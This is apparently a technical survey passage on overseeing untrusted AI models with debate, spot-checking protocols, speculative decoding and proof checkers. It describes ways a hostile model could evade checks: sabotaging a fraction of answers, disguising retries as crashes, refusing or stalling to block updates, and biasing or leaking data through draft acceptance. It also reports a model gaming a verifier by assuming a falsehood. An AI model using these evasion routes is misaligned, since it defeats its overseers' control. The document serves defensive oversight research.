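### Flaws that nobody can find

The proposer must also write out, or at least be able to produce, an argument that people could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that this argument can be far too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short. The alternative is to split a claim into smaller claims and examine only the disputed ones.

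In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem with this approach that they call *obfuscated arguments*. In a standard example, the dishonest proposer claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes. The proposer splits this claim into ten: there is no factor in the first range of numbers, none in the second, and so on. Both models know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, so they know that one of the ten claims is false. But neither knows which, because finding out would mean factoring the number. The critic has to pick a range, so it probably picks a wrong one and loses the debate despite being right.

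*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) turns the critic into an *estimator*, which gives a probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then picks one claim and bets that its probability is too high or too low. They debate that claim in the same way, and so on until a person judges the last claim.

Suppose the smaller factor in the example is equally likely to be in any of the ten ranges. The estimator rates the main claim as false and gives each smaller claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover bets that one of these probabilities is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero, so it can't profit from a flaw that neither model can find.

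However, some true arguments now fail. Suppose a true claim depends on ten smaller claims, all true. A dishonest estimator can call the main claim false and still give each smaller claim a 90% probability of being true. The honest prover knows the estimator is completely wrong about the main claim, but can only point to an error of ten percentage points in any smaller one.

The protocol compensates by raising the stakes at each level by a factor ρ. This works for arguments that are *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main answer changes with probability at most ρε. A claim that depends on ten smaller claims all being true has ρ = 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a majority vote. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority,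 so ρ = 4.

With d levels, an honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Suppose an argument rests on 10,000 human judgements, with each claim splitting into ten smaller ones over four levels. If every judgement must be favourable, so that ρ = 10, the guaranteed payoff is 1/100,000. The estimator's errors must be smaller than this, and its work grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so it would do at least 10 billion units of work to avoid 10,000 judgements. Its work also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims, and this is about a billion for q = 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim a saving only for arguments in which ρ is much smaller than q.

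Stability matters only for proving true claims. If a dishonest prover uses an unstable argument, some estimator with more computing power than the prover can still limit the prover's average gain. But this guarantee is an average over a fixed distribution of questions. Under the theorem's conditions, the trained prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, so with ε = 0.2%, up to 1% of its answers could be wrong, including any it chose to sabotage. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

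### Returning to a single prover

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that overseers can count on having two evenly matched models, one of which is truthful. They ask what a single prover can do when the computation queries a black box.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, had already proved that no protocol can help with every such computation. For some computations of t steps, the verifier must itself ask the black box a number of questions proportional to t, whatever the prover sends. This is true even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages and the prover has limited computing power. The proof uses a black box that answers each new question at random, so one answer gives no information about another.

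To see why, suppose the claim is that people would approve an odd number of the 10,000 actions. Changing any single judgement changes whether the claim is true. If the claim is false, a cheating prover can pick one action at random, pretend that people would judge it the opposite way, and otherwise do exactly what an honest prover would do. If people really did judge that action the opposite way, the claim would be true and the verifier should accept it. A verifier that asks people about 500 actions has a 5% chance of asking about the changed one. The other 95% of the time, it sees exactly what it would see if the claim were true, so it accepts the false claim.

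Chen and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the computation's output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the black box's answers are wrong. They call such a computation ε-robust, a term unrelated to the robustness bounds for algorithms with predictions.

Suppose an overseer will approve an agent's work if people would approve at least 95% of its 10,000 actions. If they would approve 9,700, then 100 wrong answers can't change the result, so the rule tolerates ε = 1%. If they would approve 9,520, then 21 wrong answers could change it. The theorems require the tolerance to hold for every input, so the overseer would have to rule out cases this close to the limit or handle them separately.

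### Spot-checking the prover's record

With this assumption, the prover can write down all 10,000 questions with a claimed human answer to each. The overseer then asks people a random sample of the questions. If more than 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, the chance that 460 random checks all miss the errors is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 1%. If 1% or fewer are wrong, the checks may well miss them, but the output is still correct.

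The overseer also needs to know that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. Once the answers are recorded, deriving the output from them is an ordinary computation with no black box, so standard interactive proofs can verify it.

The prover must not be able to change its record after it learns which entries the overseer wants to see. One of Chen and colleagues' protocols prevents this with a *hash tree*, which gives the record a short fingerprint. The prover sends the fingerprint first, and later reveals entries with evidence that they match it. To change the record undetected, the prover would need two different records with the same fingerprint, which cryptographers assume nobody can find with realistic computing power. This protocol uses 2/ε checks, or 200 for ε = 1%, and they miss an excess of wrong answers up to 13% of the time.

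The 460 checks would also be enough for a million judgements if the output could tolerate 1% of them being wrong. But the saving disappears as the output tolerates fewer errors. If a computation with 10,000 judgements can tolerate only ten wrong answers, the overseer needs about 3,420 checks to have a 99% chance of finding at least one of eleven wrong answers. If a single wrong judgement can change the output, the overseer needs 9,900 checks for the same chance of finding it. A single wrong judgement can change the answer to whether "every action complied", so spot-checking can't replace the critic in a debate about that claim.

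Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more tolerant through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer, but leave formalising this as an open problem. Simple repetition mainly helps against scattered errors and isn't enough against a hostile prover. If five people answer each of the 10,000 questions, the prover can flip one majority by falsifying 3 of the 50,000 answers. Catching that with 99% probability takes about 39,000 checks, which is more work than the 10,000 judgements needed to ask one person each question.

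The overseer also doesn't need a prover to check the 95% rule, because a random audit would estimate the approval rate directly. A prover is more useful when the answers feed into a longer computation. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. People judge whether each study has a clear flaw, and the later statistics depend on which studies remain.

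### Why the prover sends checksums

Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are safe against provers with unlimited computing power, which could break the hash tree. These rely on an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long record. If more than a fraction ε of the entries would have to change for the record to produce the claimed output, the verifier rejects it with high probability. When the computation is ε-robust, the true record is always that far from supporting a false claim.

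If the input determines all the questions in advance, the verifier can confirm each entry it reads. It uses an ordinary interactive proof to check that the prover wrote down the right question, and a person supplies the answer.

A problem arises when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose people first say what each action was for, and then whether the action was reasonable for that purpose. The verifier tolerates a few wrong answers about purpose, so it would accept many slightly different sets of these answers. Each set leads to different later questions. The prover could switch between sets depending on which entries the verifier asked for.

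To stop this, the protocol requires the prover to start by sending a *checksum* of each level's answers. Chen and colleagues design the checksums so that no two versions close to the true one have the same checksum, which commits the prover to a single version.

Suppose the answers are 0 or 1 and the verifier tolerates one error. The prover could send the sum of the answers, and the sum of each answer multiplied by its position in the list. Two different versions with at most one error each differ in at most two places. If their first sums match, one version has a 1 where the other has a 0, and the reverse in a second place. Their second sums then differ by the distance between the two places, so no two such versions share both sums. Tolerating 100 errors takes 200 such sums, which the prover can send instead of all 10,000 answers. The sums don't show whether the answers are true, so people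 still have to check some of the answers.

The table gives the resources needed, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here ℓ is the total number of judgements, d is the number of levels of questions, D is the longest chain of steps in the computation, and n is the length of the input. The chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2^(−σ) in the first two rows, at most 1/2 in the third, and negligible in the last.

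| Setting | Safe against | Questions to the black box | Rounds | Verifier's computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, questions fixed in advance | Any prover | σ/ε | D | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| ε-robust, d levels of questions | Any prover | σd/ε | dD | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| ε-robust, any questions, with a hash tree | Provers with realistic computing power | 1/ε | Constant | 1/ε + n |
| Black box is a low-degree polynomial | Provers with realistic computing power | 1 | About log n | n |

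With ε = 1%, three levels of questions and an error probability below 1% (σ = 7), the second row gives 7 × 3 / 0.01 = 2,100 judgements. If ε stays fixed, the verifier's computing time still grows in proportion to the number of judgements because of the term εℓD, but a computer does this part of the work.

The last row assumes that the black box's answers are values of a polynomial of limited degree, rather than requiring a tolerant computation. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at very few points, so comparing the prover's record with the black box at one random point almost always exposes a lie. A database can be put into this form, but human judgement is a poor fit because a random point usually doesn't correspond to a question you could ask a person.

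Chen and colleagues report no experiments, and they list as an open question which real oversight tasks are tolerant enough. All their protocols also require a written description of the computation, so an overseer can't use them without specifying how human judgements should combine into a verdict.

### Confidential data and signed answers

Sometimes the verifier isn't allowed to see the evidence. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a company that wants to confirm that an AI-designed drug molecule passes certain laboratory tests, while the designer keeps the molecule's structure secret. A *zero-knowledge* proof would convince the company that the molecule passes without revealing anything else about it.

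They prove that some computations that consult a black box have no such proofs, even if the verifier can run for longer than the computation takes. A cheating designer could pick any molecule, pretend that it passed every test, and otherwise behave honestly. The company can catch this only by testing that molecule, so a sound protocol must let it learn which molecule to test. An honest designer would then have to reveal the structure too. The proof assumes that test results are random and unrelated to each other, so private checks may still be possible in some applications.

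Debate doesn't help with privacy. If both models know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only the honest prover knows it, the same impossibility proof applies.

Privacy becomes possible if the laboratory digitally signs each result. The designer can then prove that it holds a molecule and a set of validly signed results that support the claim. Checking a signature doesn't require repeating the test, so the statement no longer contains a black box and standard zero-knowledge methods apply. The proof assumes that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. The laboratory still sees the molecule, and the company must trust it to sign only genuine results and to protect its signing key.

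Chiesa and colleagues point out that signatures also give overseers an alternative to debate and ε-robustness. If people signed their judgements, a model could prove without an honest critic that all 10,000 actions complied, even though a single judgement could flip the result. But the model would need a signature for each judgement, so people would still have to make all 10,000. Signing therefore saves human work only if many verifiers reuse the same judgements. The approach is more attractive when the black box is a database that can sign answers automatically.

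### Building a cheap model with a powerful untrusted one

An overseer might also ask a powerful untrusted AI to *distil* human judgement, which means building a model that imitates it and takes little compute to run. This model could give a disastrously wrong answer to one critical question. A theorem from 2025 describes conditions under which the overseer can catch such an error.

The overseer first collects human answers to n³ random questions, where n is the length of a question in bits. It then considers the functions in some known family that agree with all of these answers. If n² bits are enough to describe any function in the family, the family has at most 2^(n²) functions. A function that disagrees with people on at least 1/n of all questions has a chance of at most about e^(−n²) of matching every collected answer. So almost certainly, every function that matches them all disagrees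 with people on less than 1/n of questions.

Later, whenever the model of human judgement answers a question, the AI must prove that more than 99% of the surviving functions give the same answer. If it can't, the overseer flags the question. These proofs are possible because the recorded human answers define the set of surviving functions, so they don't have to deal with a black box. If an honest AI has built an exact copy of human judgement and n is large enough, the overseer will flag at most 1% of questions. If the model is wrong on the critical question, the overseer will flag that question with about 98% probability.

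This result needs strong assumptions. Human judgement must have a short description, and the AI must be able to do enormous computations for its proofs and remain available to prove every answer. The critical question must also come up at random, because a hostile AI that could choose the question could look for one that most of the surviving functions get wrong. The overseer would also need n³ human answers, which is a billion for a 1,000-bit question (about 125 characters).

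### Refusing, stalling and trying again

A single prover can still make these protocols fail without getting a false claim accepted, either by refusing to take part or by answering so slowly that the proof is useless. The overseer therefore needs a deadline and a fallback, which is usually to ask people all the questions.

An honest prover can also fail. Chen and colleagues assume the prover can consult the black box, but a real model would have to predict most of the human answers. A model that predicts each answer with 99% accuracy has only about a 1% chance of passing 460 checks without a mismatch. A model would need 99.99% accuracy to pass 95% of the time. The overseer could allow a few mismatches, but would then need more checks to tell an honest but imperfect model from a dishonest one.

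A failed proof is only weak evidence that the claim is false. If an overseer treated failure as disproof, a hostile model could block a safe security update by refusing to prove it safe. The model could also prove only the true claims that suited it.

Repeated attempts are harmless with formal proofs, but they create a further risk here. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting a false claim accepted, a prover that can try 100 times, with new random checks each time, has up to a 63% chance of success. It could disguise these attempts as crashes by breaking off whenever the overseer asks about a false entry. The overseer should count every interrupted run as a failed attempt, and set the number of checks to keep the total chance of error low across all permitted attempts. Doubling the checks from 460 to 920 reduces the chance of error to about 0.01% per attempt, or about 1% over 100 attempts.

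## Experiments on speculative decoding

Companies that run language models already use *speculative decoding* to speed them up. A small *draft model*, the untrusted predictor, guesses the next few words of a response. The large *target model*, whose text the user wants, is the trusted verifier and decides which guesses to keep. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) reports a usual speed-up of 2 to 5 times and names Google and the chip company Cerebras among the users.

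### The algorithm and its proof

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible token, draws one, adds it to the text and starts again. A 500-token response therefore takes 500 consecutive passes through the target model. Much of the time in each pass goes to reading the model's weights from memory, so scoring five positions in one pass takes about as long as scoring one. To score five positions at once, the target must already have candidate text for them, which the draft model supplies.

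*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) gives the following procedure, where q is the draft model's probability for a token and p is the target model's.

1. The draft model writes γ tokens, drawing each one from its own probabilities q.
2. The target model computes p for all γ positions, and for the position after them, in one pass.
3. From left to right, the system accepts each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
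4. At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the normalised excess of p over q, which is max(0, p − q) divided by its sum over all tokens.
5. If the system accepts the whole draft, it draws one more token from p.

Suppose the target model is writing a test report, and its probabilities for the next word are 50% for "passed", 30% for "failed" and 20% for "stalled". The draft model's probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%. If the draft model proposes "passed", the system accepts it with probability 50/70. It always accepts the other two words. When it rejects "passed", which happens 20% of the time overall, it picks "failed" or "stalled" with equal probability, because the target's probability exceeds the draft model's by 10 points for each. The final probabilities therefore match the target's, with 70% × 50/70 = 50% for "passed", 20% + 10% =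 30% for "failed", and 10% + 10% = 20% for "stalled".

In the general proof, a token x can enter the text in two ways. The draft model may propose x and the system may accept it, which has probability q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)). Alternatively, the system may reject the draft model's token and draw x as the replacement. If β is the total probability of acceptance, the system rejects with probability 1 − β, which is also the sum of the excesses p − min(p, q) over all tokens. It then draws x with probability [p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))]/(1 − β), so the second way has probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). The two probabilities add up to p(x).

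The proof works for any q. If the draft model always proposes a word the target would never write, the system always rejects it and draws the replacement from p. The same argument applies at each position, so the proof covers the whole response.

### What the draft model must not control

*LoopSpec* (2026) states that the guarantee holds for "any valid proposal distribution". The word "valid" matters if the draft model is hostile, because *LoopSpec* and the original papers assume that the drafted tokens actually come from the distribution q that the acceptance test uses.

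A draft model that reports its own probabilities could break this assumption. In the example above, it could propose "passed" every time while reporting a probability of only 10%. The ratio p/q would be 5, so the system would always accept, and "passed" would appear 100% of the time instead of 50%. The overseer can prevent this by having trusted code draw the tokens from the reported q. Alternatively, the system can ignore the reported probabilities and treat each proposal as certain (q = 1). It then accepts "passed" with probability 50% and otherwise chooses between the other two words in proportion to p, which again gives the right result. Either way, the draft model must not have access to the random numbers for the acceptance test before it makes its proposal.

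The guarantee also holds only up to rounding errors. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, who developed the method independently, describe it as exact "within hardware numerics" in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023). Scoring several positions together changes the order of the arithmetic, so rounding can change a token, and one changed token can change the rest of the response. Even without a draft model, repeated runs with the same random seed often produce different outputs, as Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

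Chen and colleagues therefore compared the quality of the outputs instead of checking for identical text. Their target model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, and their draft model had 4 billion. On a set of 164 programming problems, Chinchilla scored 45.1% alone and 47.0% with drafting, a difference of three problems. Its scores for summarising news were also almost the same with and without drafting.

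### How much time drafting saves

Let α be the average probability of accepting a drafted token. Every round produces one token from the target, plus each drafted token that survives along with all those before it. If the acceptance tests are independent, the expected number of tokens per target pass is

1 + α + α² + ... + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α).

If each drafted token is accepted with probability α = 0.8 and each round drafts γ = 4 tokens, a round produces 3.36 tokens on average. If drafting one token takes 5% as long as a target pass, a round takes as long as 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2 target passes, and the speed-up is 3.36/1.2 = 2.8. If the system rejects every drafted token, each round still produces one token, so generation takes 1.2 times as long as it would without drafting.

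These figures correspond to consistency and robustness, but they compare the method with ordinary decoding instead of the best possible method. The number of drafted tokens works like the trust parameter in ski rental, because drafting more tokens increases both the speedup from a good draft model and the slowdown from a bad one.

| Tokens drafted per round | Speed-up, perfect draft | Speed-up, α = 0.8 | Time if every draft fails |
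|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.71 | 1.05 times ordinary |
| 4 | 4.17 | 2.80 | 1.20 times ordinary |
| 10 | 7.33 | 3.05 | 1.50 times ordinary |

The last column assumes that the draft model answers on time, so the overseer needs to set a deadline here too, after which the target model continues without the draft model.

The figures in the table also depend on the hardware having spare computing power. With γ = 4, the target scores five positions in every round, including those it discards. Leviathan and colleagues give a formula for the total arithmetic. If drafting a token takes 5% of the target's arithmetic per token, the total is 55% higher than in ordinary decoding at α = 0.8, and 5.2 times as high if every draft fails. On a busy server handling many requests together, arithmetic can become the bottleneck, and failed drafts then slow decoding by more than the factor of 1.2 that applies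 when there is power to spare.

In Leviathan and colleagues' experiments, a larger draft model sometimes gave a smaller speed-up. They used T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, to translate English into German. A draft model with 77 million parameters had 62% of its tokens accepted and made translation 2.6 times as fast. One with 800 million parameters had 71% accepted but made translation only 1.4 times as fast, because drafting took longer. Even a table of which token tends to follow which had about 20% of its tokens accepted, for which the formula gives a speed-up of 1.25. In the Chinchilla tests, speed-ups ranged from 1.92 for summaries to 2.46 for code, which tends to contain more predictable sequences.

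### Inputs that make drafts fail

Three studies from 2026 test whether an outsider can make the drafts fail. The outsider doesn't change either model, but controls some of the text that the models read and uses a copy of the target model to prepare it. *Mistletoe* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2026) and *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) add a short string to the user's prompt. *Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) puts the string inside a document that the model has to process, such as a news article, which an outsider could more realistically do.

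The table gives one or two results from each study, before and after the attack. EAGLE-3 is a small add-on that drafts text using the target model's internal activity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so unnatural text scores higher.

| Study | Models and task | Tokens per target pass | Speed | Output quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Vicuna-13B with EAGLE-3, school maths | 5.95 → 2.79 | 5.47 → 1.83 times ordinary | Perplexity 2.5 → 49.2 |
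| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B with a 0.5B draft model, school maths | 6.03 → 3.68 | 81 → 52 tokens per second | Accuracy 82.1% → 80.2% |
| Jones and colleagues | Vicuna-13B with EAGLE-3, school maths | 5.93 → 4.60 | 3.44 → 2.74 times ordinary | Accuracy 26.5% → 17.6% |
| Jones and colleagues | Vicuna-13B with EAGLE-3, news summaries | 5.68 → 1.77 | 3.40 → 1.42 times ordinary | Summary score 24.2 → 9.7 |

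Sun and colleagues tested five drafting methods on two sizes of Vicuna, an open chatbot model. On average, tokens per pass fell by 27–29%, depending on the task, and the speed-up fell by about half. Tokens per pass is the more reliable measure. One method, Medusa, supposedly made Vicuna-13B 3.39 times as fast while producing only 2.51 tokens per target pass. This is possible only if the ordinary decoding used for comparison took longer per pass than the speculative system did.

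Jones and colleagues tested seven methods and found smaller effects. When the target always chose its most probable token, their stronger attack reduced the average speed-up by 12% for code, 18% for maths and 37% for summaries. Twenty random tokens had almost no effect on maths or summaries. When the target sampled its tokens at random, some attacked summaries took longer than they would have without drafting. The worst average result was 0.90 times ordinary speed.

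The studies give conflicting evidence on whether an attack can slow the system without visibly damaging the output. Sun and colleagues say that their attack preserves quality, but a rise in perplexity from 2.5 to 49.2 is hard to reconcile with that claim. Wang and colleagues' main result is the best evidence for a hidden slowdown, since accuracy fell by only two points while the average answer took 62% longer. The damage was greater in other tests. With Llama models of 70 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy on the maths problems fell from 87.2% to 80.2%. When Wang and colleagues reused the string from the Qwen maths test on programming problems, the share solved fell from 82.9% to 68.3%, and on news summaries the quality score fell by almost four fifths.

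Jones and colleagues tested the trade-off by penalising changes to the target's output. In all but one setting, the strongest penalty recovered 70–93% of the lost accuracy but removed 66–95% of the reduction in tokens per pass. Most of the slowdown in these settings therefore came from pushing the target into writing unusual text, which the draft model couldn't predict. The exception used a separate draft model that read the added string itself. The attack reduced tokens per pass by 12–16% in that setting, however strong the penalty was.

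The poor summaries don't contradict the theorem, which compares the output with what the target would write from the same input. Without a draft model, the target would have written equally poor summaries of those articles.

None of these studies tested a hostile draft model, which could easily get every draft rejected by proposing tokens that the target would never use. The overseer can limit the loss by monitoring the acceptance rate and turning drafting off if it falls sharply, as Wang and colleagues suggest. With the figures used earlier, 50 rounds of failed drafts waste the equivalent of 10 target passes. Turning drafting off doesn't change the output distribution, because the target's next-token probabilities are the same either way.

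### Leaks through timing

A system can also reveal private information through its speed, even when its output is exactly right. Computer processors have leaked information this way, and Leviathan and colleagues took the idea of speculative decoding from processors. A processor often needs a value from memory to know which instruction comes next. Instead of waiting for the value, it guesses, runs ahead, and discards the results if the guess was wrong.

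*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that a processor's speculative work can leak secrets even if the processor discards the results. Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies inside a table before reading it. An attacker makes many valid requests, so that the processor predicts the check will succeed, and then requests the position of a password stored outside the table. The processor reads the password before the check finishes, and uses it to choose a second location to read. When the check fails, the processor restores its earlier state, but data from the second read stays in the cache, a small fast memory. The attacker times their own reads to find out which location is in the cache, and this reveals part of the password.

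Designers had assumed these discarded errors didn't matter for security, because the program's results were always correct. Kocher and colleagues found the weakness in Intel, AMD and ARM processors, which are used in billions of devices.

Speculative decoding can leak information through the number of accepted tokens. A chatbot usually sends its response as it writes it. When the target accepts four drafted tokens, five arrive together, and when it rejects the first, only one arrives. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets. Someone who controls a router between the user and the chatbot can therefore see which parts of the response were easy to predict.

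Wei and colleagues recorded these patterns for 50 medical questions and then tried to use them to identify which question a user had asked. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. They identified the question in 78–100% of cases, depending on the drafting method, when the chatbot's responses had little randomness, and in 24–99.6% when they had more. One of the methods copies its drafts from a stored collection of text. A user could extract more than 25 tokens of this confidential collection per second by crafting questions and watching which drafts the target accepted.

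In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used packet timing to tell medical conversations from programming ones. On open systems with speculative decoding or similar methods, they were right 89.5–99.8% of the time after several exchanges. On the ChatGPT website in 2024, they were right about 80% of the time from a single response. They didn't know which methods OpenAI was using, but the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests twice as fast as hard ones, which suggests that OpenAI was using some shortcut.

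A hostile draft model might leak information on purpose, although neither study tested this. It could read a private prompt and make its drafts good or bad in a pattern that encodes the contents. If it drafts four tokens per round, the target can accept anywhere from zero to four of them, so each round could leak at most about 2.3 bits. The output would still follow the target's distribution, so checking the text wouldn't reveal the leak.

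Defences give up some of the benefit of speculative decoding. Wei and colleagues found that padding every packet to the same size reduced the accuracy of their attack by 98%, but made the packets' contents 230 times as large. Sending tokens in larger groups reduced the accuracy by up to half without increasing the size. *Mirage* (2026) hides a different leak, from memory shared between users, by delaying fast responses so that they look like slow ones. A similar delay could hide the acceptance pattern in speculative decoding, but users would lose much of the speed-up. The operator can also turn drafting off, although *Time Will Tell* (2024) shows that ordinary decoding also leaks some information through timing.

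### Acceptance rules that give up the guarantee

Some systems accept more drafts than the theorem allows. Leviathan and colleagues describe a *lenience* factor l between 0 and 1, which multiplies q in the acceptance test. Each token's probability is then at most 1/l times its proper value. In their translation tests, the speed-up rose from 2.5 times at l = 1 to 3.1 times at l = 0.5 and 5 times at l = 0.1.

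This limit may be adequate for a draft model whose errors are accidental. But it applies to each token separately, so a hostile model can build up a large effect over several tokens. Suppose the target gives each token in a five-token phrase a 50% chance. The target would write the whole phrase about 3% of the time. With l = 0.5, a draft model that always proposes the phrase gets every token accepted, so the phrase appears 100% of the time.

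*Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) loosens the test when the target is uncertain. The ordinary test accepts a token if p/q is at least as large as a random number between 0 and 1. The looser test first subtracts a tolerance from the random number, so a token with p = 0 passes whenever the original number is below the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1 would give a hostile draft model a 10% chance per attempt of inserting a token that the target would never write. Lenience doesn't allow this, since a probability of zero stays zero whatever l is.

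When the target samples its tokens at random, Medusa and another drafting method, Hydra, use *typical acceptance*, which accepts any drafted token that the target gives enough probability. The draft model can then choose any acceptable token, even one the target would rarely sample. This gives the draft model more influence over the text, but in Jones and colleagues' tests it also made the two methods harder to slow down. Their stronger attack reduced the number of tokens per pass by 18%, compared with 22% when the system accepted only the target's most probable token.

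### What the target model doesn't check

The exact acceptance rule guarantees that the text has the same distribution as the target model's own text, but it doesn't test whether the text is true or safe. Chinchilla left more than half of the programming problems unsolved both with and without drafting. Likewise, if a target model inserts a security flaw into 2% of its programs, the rate will still be 2% with a draft model.

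Speculative decoding could still help an overseer who already trusts a language model to review an agent's work. An untrusted draft model could guess the text of each review without changing the distribution of the reviewer's verdicts or its rate of mistakes. A rejected guess also couldn't persuade the reviewer, because the system removes it before the reviewer continues.

The 2.8x speed-up doesn't carry over to other kinds of checking, such as a person reading reports one at a time, because it depends on hardware that can score five positions in about the time it takes to score one.

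## Experiments with models that write proofs or guide solvers

A proof checker gives a stronger guarantee than the target model in speculative decoding, which is trusted but can still write false text. If the checker works correctly, any statement it accepts follows from the stated axioms, whoever wrote the proof. Researchers have used untrusted models both to write whole proofs and to guide solvers that search for proofs.

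### What a proof kernel checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A proof may come from a person, a search program or a language model. Lean turns it into a complete record of the reasoning, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules.

De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives a simple example. A number n is odd if there is a k such that n = 2k + 1, so a proof that 3 is odd has to supply k. Choosing k = 2 would require 3 = 5, so Lean immediately rejects that proof, but it accepts one with k = 1. The same test applies if k is a huge number that took months to find.

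A Lean proof is a certificate that anyone can submit, including a hostile model. Persuasive comments in the file have no effect because they never reach the kernel.

The overseer still needs some precautions. Building a Lean project can run arbitrary code, so Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes building AI-generated projects inside a sandbox. A file may also contain extra assumptions or the word "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites a case where a model learned to satisfy a program verifier by having it assume a falsehood, from which anything follows. The overseer must therefore list everything a proof assumes. The formal statement must also mean what the overseer intended, and the kernel must be free of relevant bugs. De Moura notes that users can export a Lean proof and check it with several independently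 written kernels, which partly protects against kernel bugs.

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early trial of this arrangement in 2025. A researcher directed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to translate a 2009 paper about concurrent programs into Lean. The agent wrote a proof, ran Lean, read the error messages and tried again. It produced 2,535 lines, about half of them proofs, and got about halfway through the planned work.

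Mistakes in proofs were usually easy to fix because Lean reported them. The mistakes that took the most time were conceptual and produced no error message. The agent would write its misunderstanding into comments and later rely on those comments. The researcher thought the work had probably taken longer than doing it by hand, but didn't time a comparison.

Newer systems need less supervision. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* reports that AxiomProver, made by the startup Axiom Math, has sometimes gone from an open problem to a complete Lean proof in about 24 hours. Five journals have accepted papers containing its proofs. AxiomProver also translates the problem into Lean, and checking the proof doesn't verify that translation. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised research, warns that people still need to compare its formal statements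 with the original papers.

### Hints for checking SAT proofs

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether any combination of 1,000 permissions would let an agent read the payroll file. A program can turn this into a *SAT* problem, which is to determine whether variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions called *clauses*. If a SAT solver finds a dangerous combination, the overseer can check it by substituting the values. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the overseer has no combination to check and too many possibilities to try them all, so the solver has to supply a proof.

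Philipp gives an example with two variables and four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The proof adds two more clauses. To test a new clause, the checker assumes that it is false and looks for a contradiction.

- Clause 5 is just "x". If x is false, clause 1 makes y true, but then clause 2 fails. So x must be true.
- Clause 6 is the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 makes y true, and then clause 4 fails. So the original clauses can't all hold.

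In the *DRAT* format, which SAT competitions use, the proof would contain only the two new clauses. The checker would have to find that clauses 1 and 2 justify clause 5. That is easy here, but for a single step in a real proof, the checker may have to compute thousands of forced values, searching for the relevant clauses each time.

*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced the *LRAT* format, which adds the missing references. Clause 5 comes with the hint "1, 2" and clause 6 with "5, 3, 4". The checker looks up those clauses in that order, so it doesn't have to search.

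If the hint for clause 5 were "1, 3", the checker would assume that x is false and derive from clause 1 that y is true. Clause 3 would then already hold, so the checker would find no contradiction and reject the step.

Now suppose a hostile tool claims that clauses 1 to 3 are unsatisfiable on their own. Setting x and y to true satisfies all three, so the claim is false. Every step of the kind shown above must hold whenever the original clauses hold. The empty clause never holds, so no set of hints can get it accepted. (LRAT also allows a more general kind of step, called RAT, which may rule out some solutions but always leaves at least one if there were any.)

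The tool may also delete clauses. The checker doesn't need to test deletions, because removing a clause can't make a satisfiable problem unsatisfiable. If the tool deletes a clause that the proof needs later, the proof fails.

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues proved this protection formally for a checker that they wrote in Coq, the proof-checking program now called Rocq. For every formula c and every source of hints O,

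refute(c, O) = true ⟹ c is unsatisfiable.

Because the theorem covers every O, it makes no assumption about the honesty or competence of the program that supplies the hints.

In their system, that program is DRAT-trim, an unverified checker. It takes the solver's DRAT proof, searches for the clauses that justify each step, and writes them into an LRAT proof. DRAT-trim might turn a faulty solver proof into a valid LRAT proof. This is harmless because the verified checker tests the LRAT proof against the original formula.

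### How long the checks take

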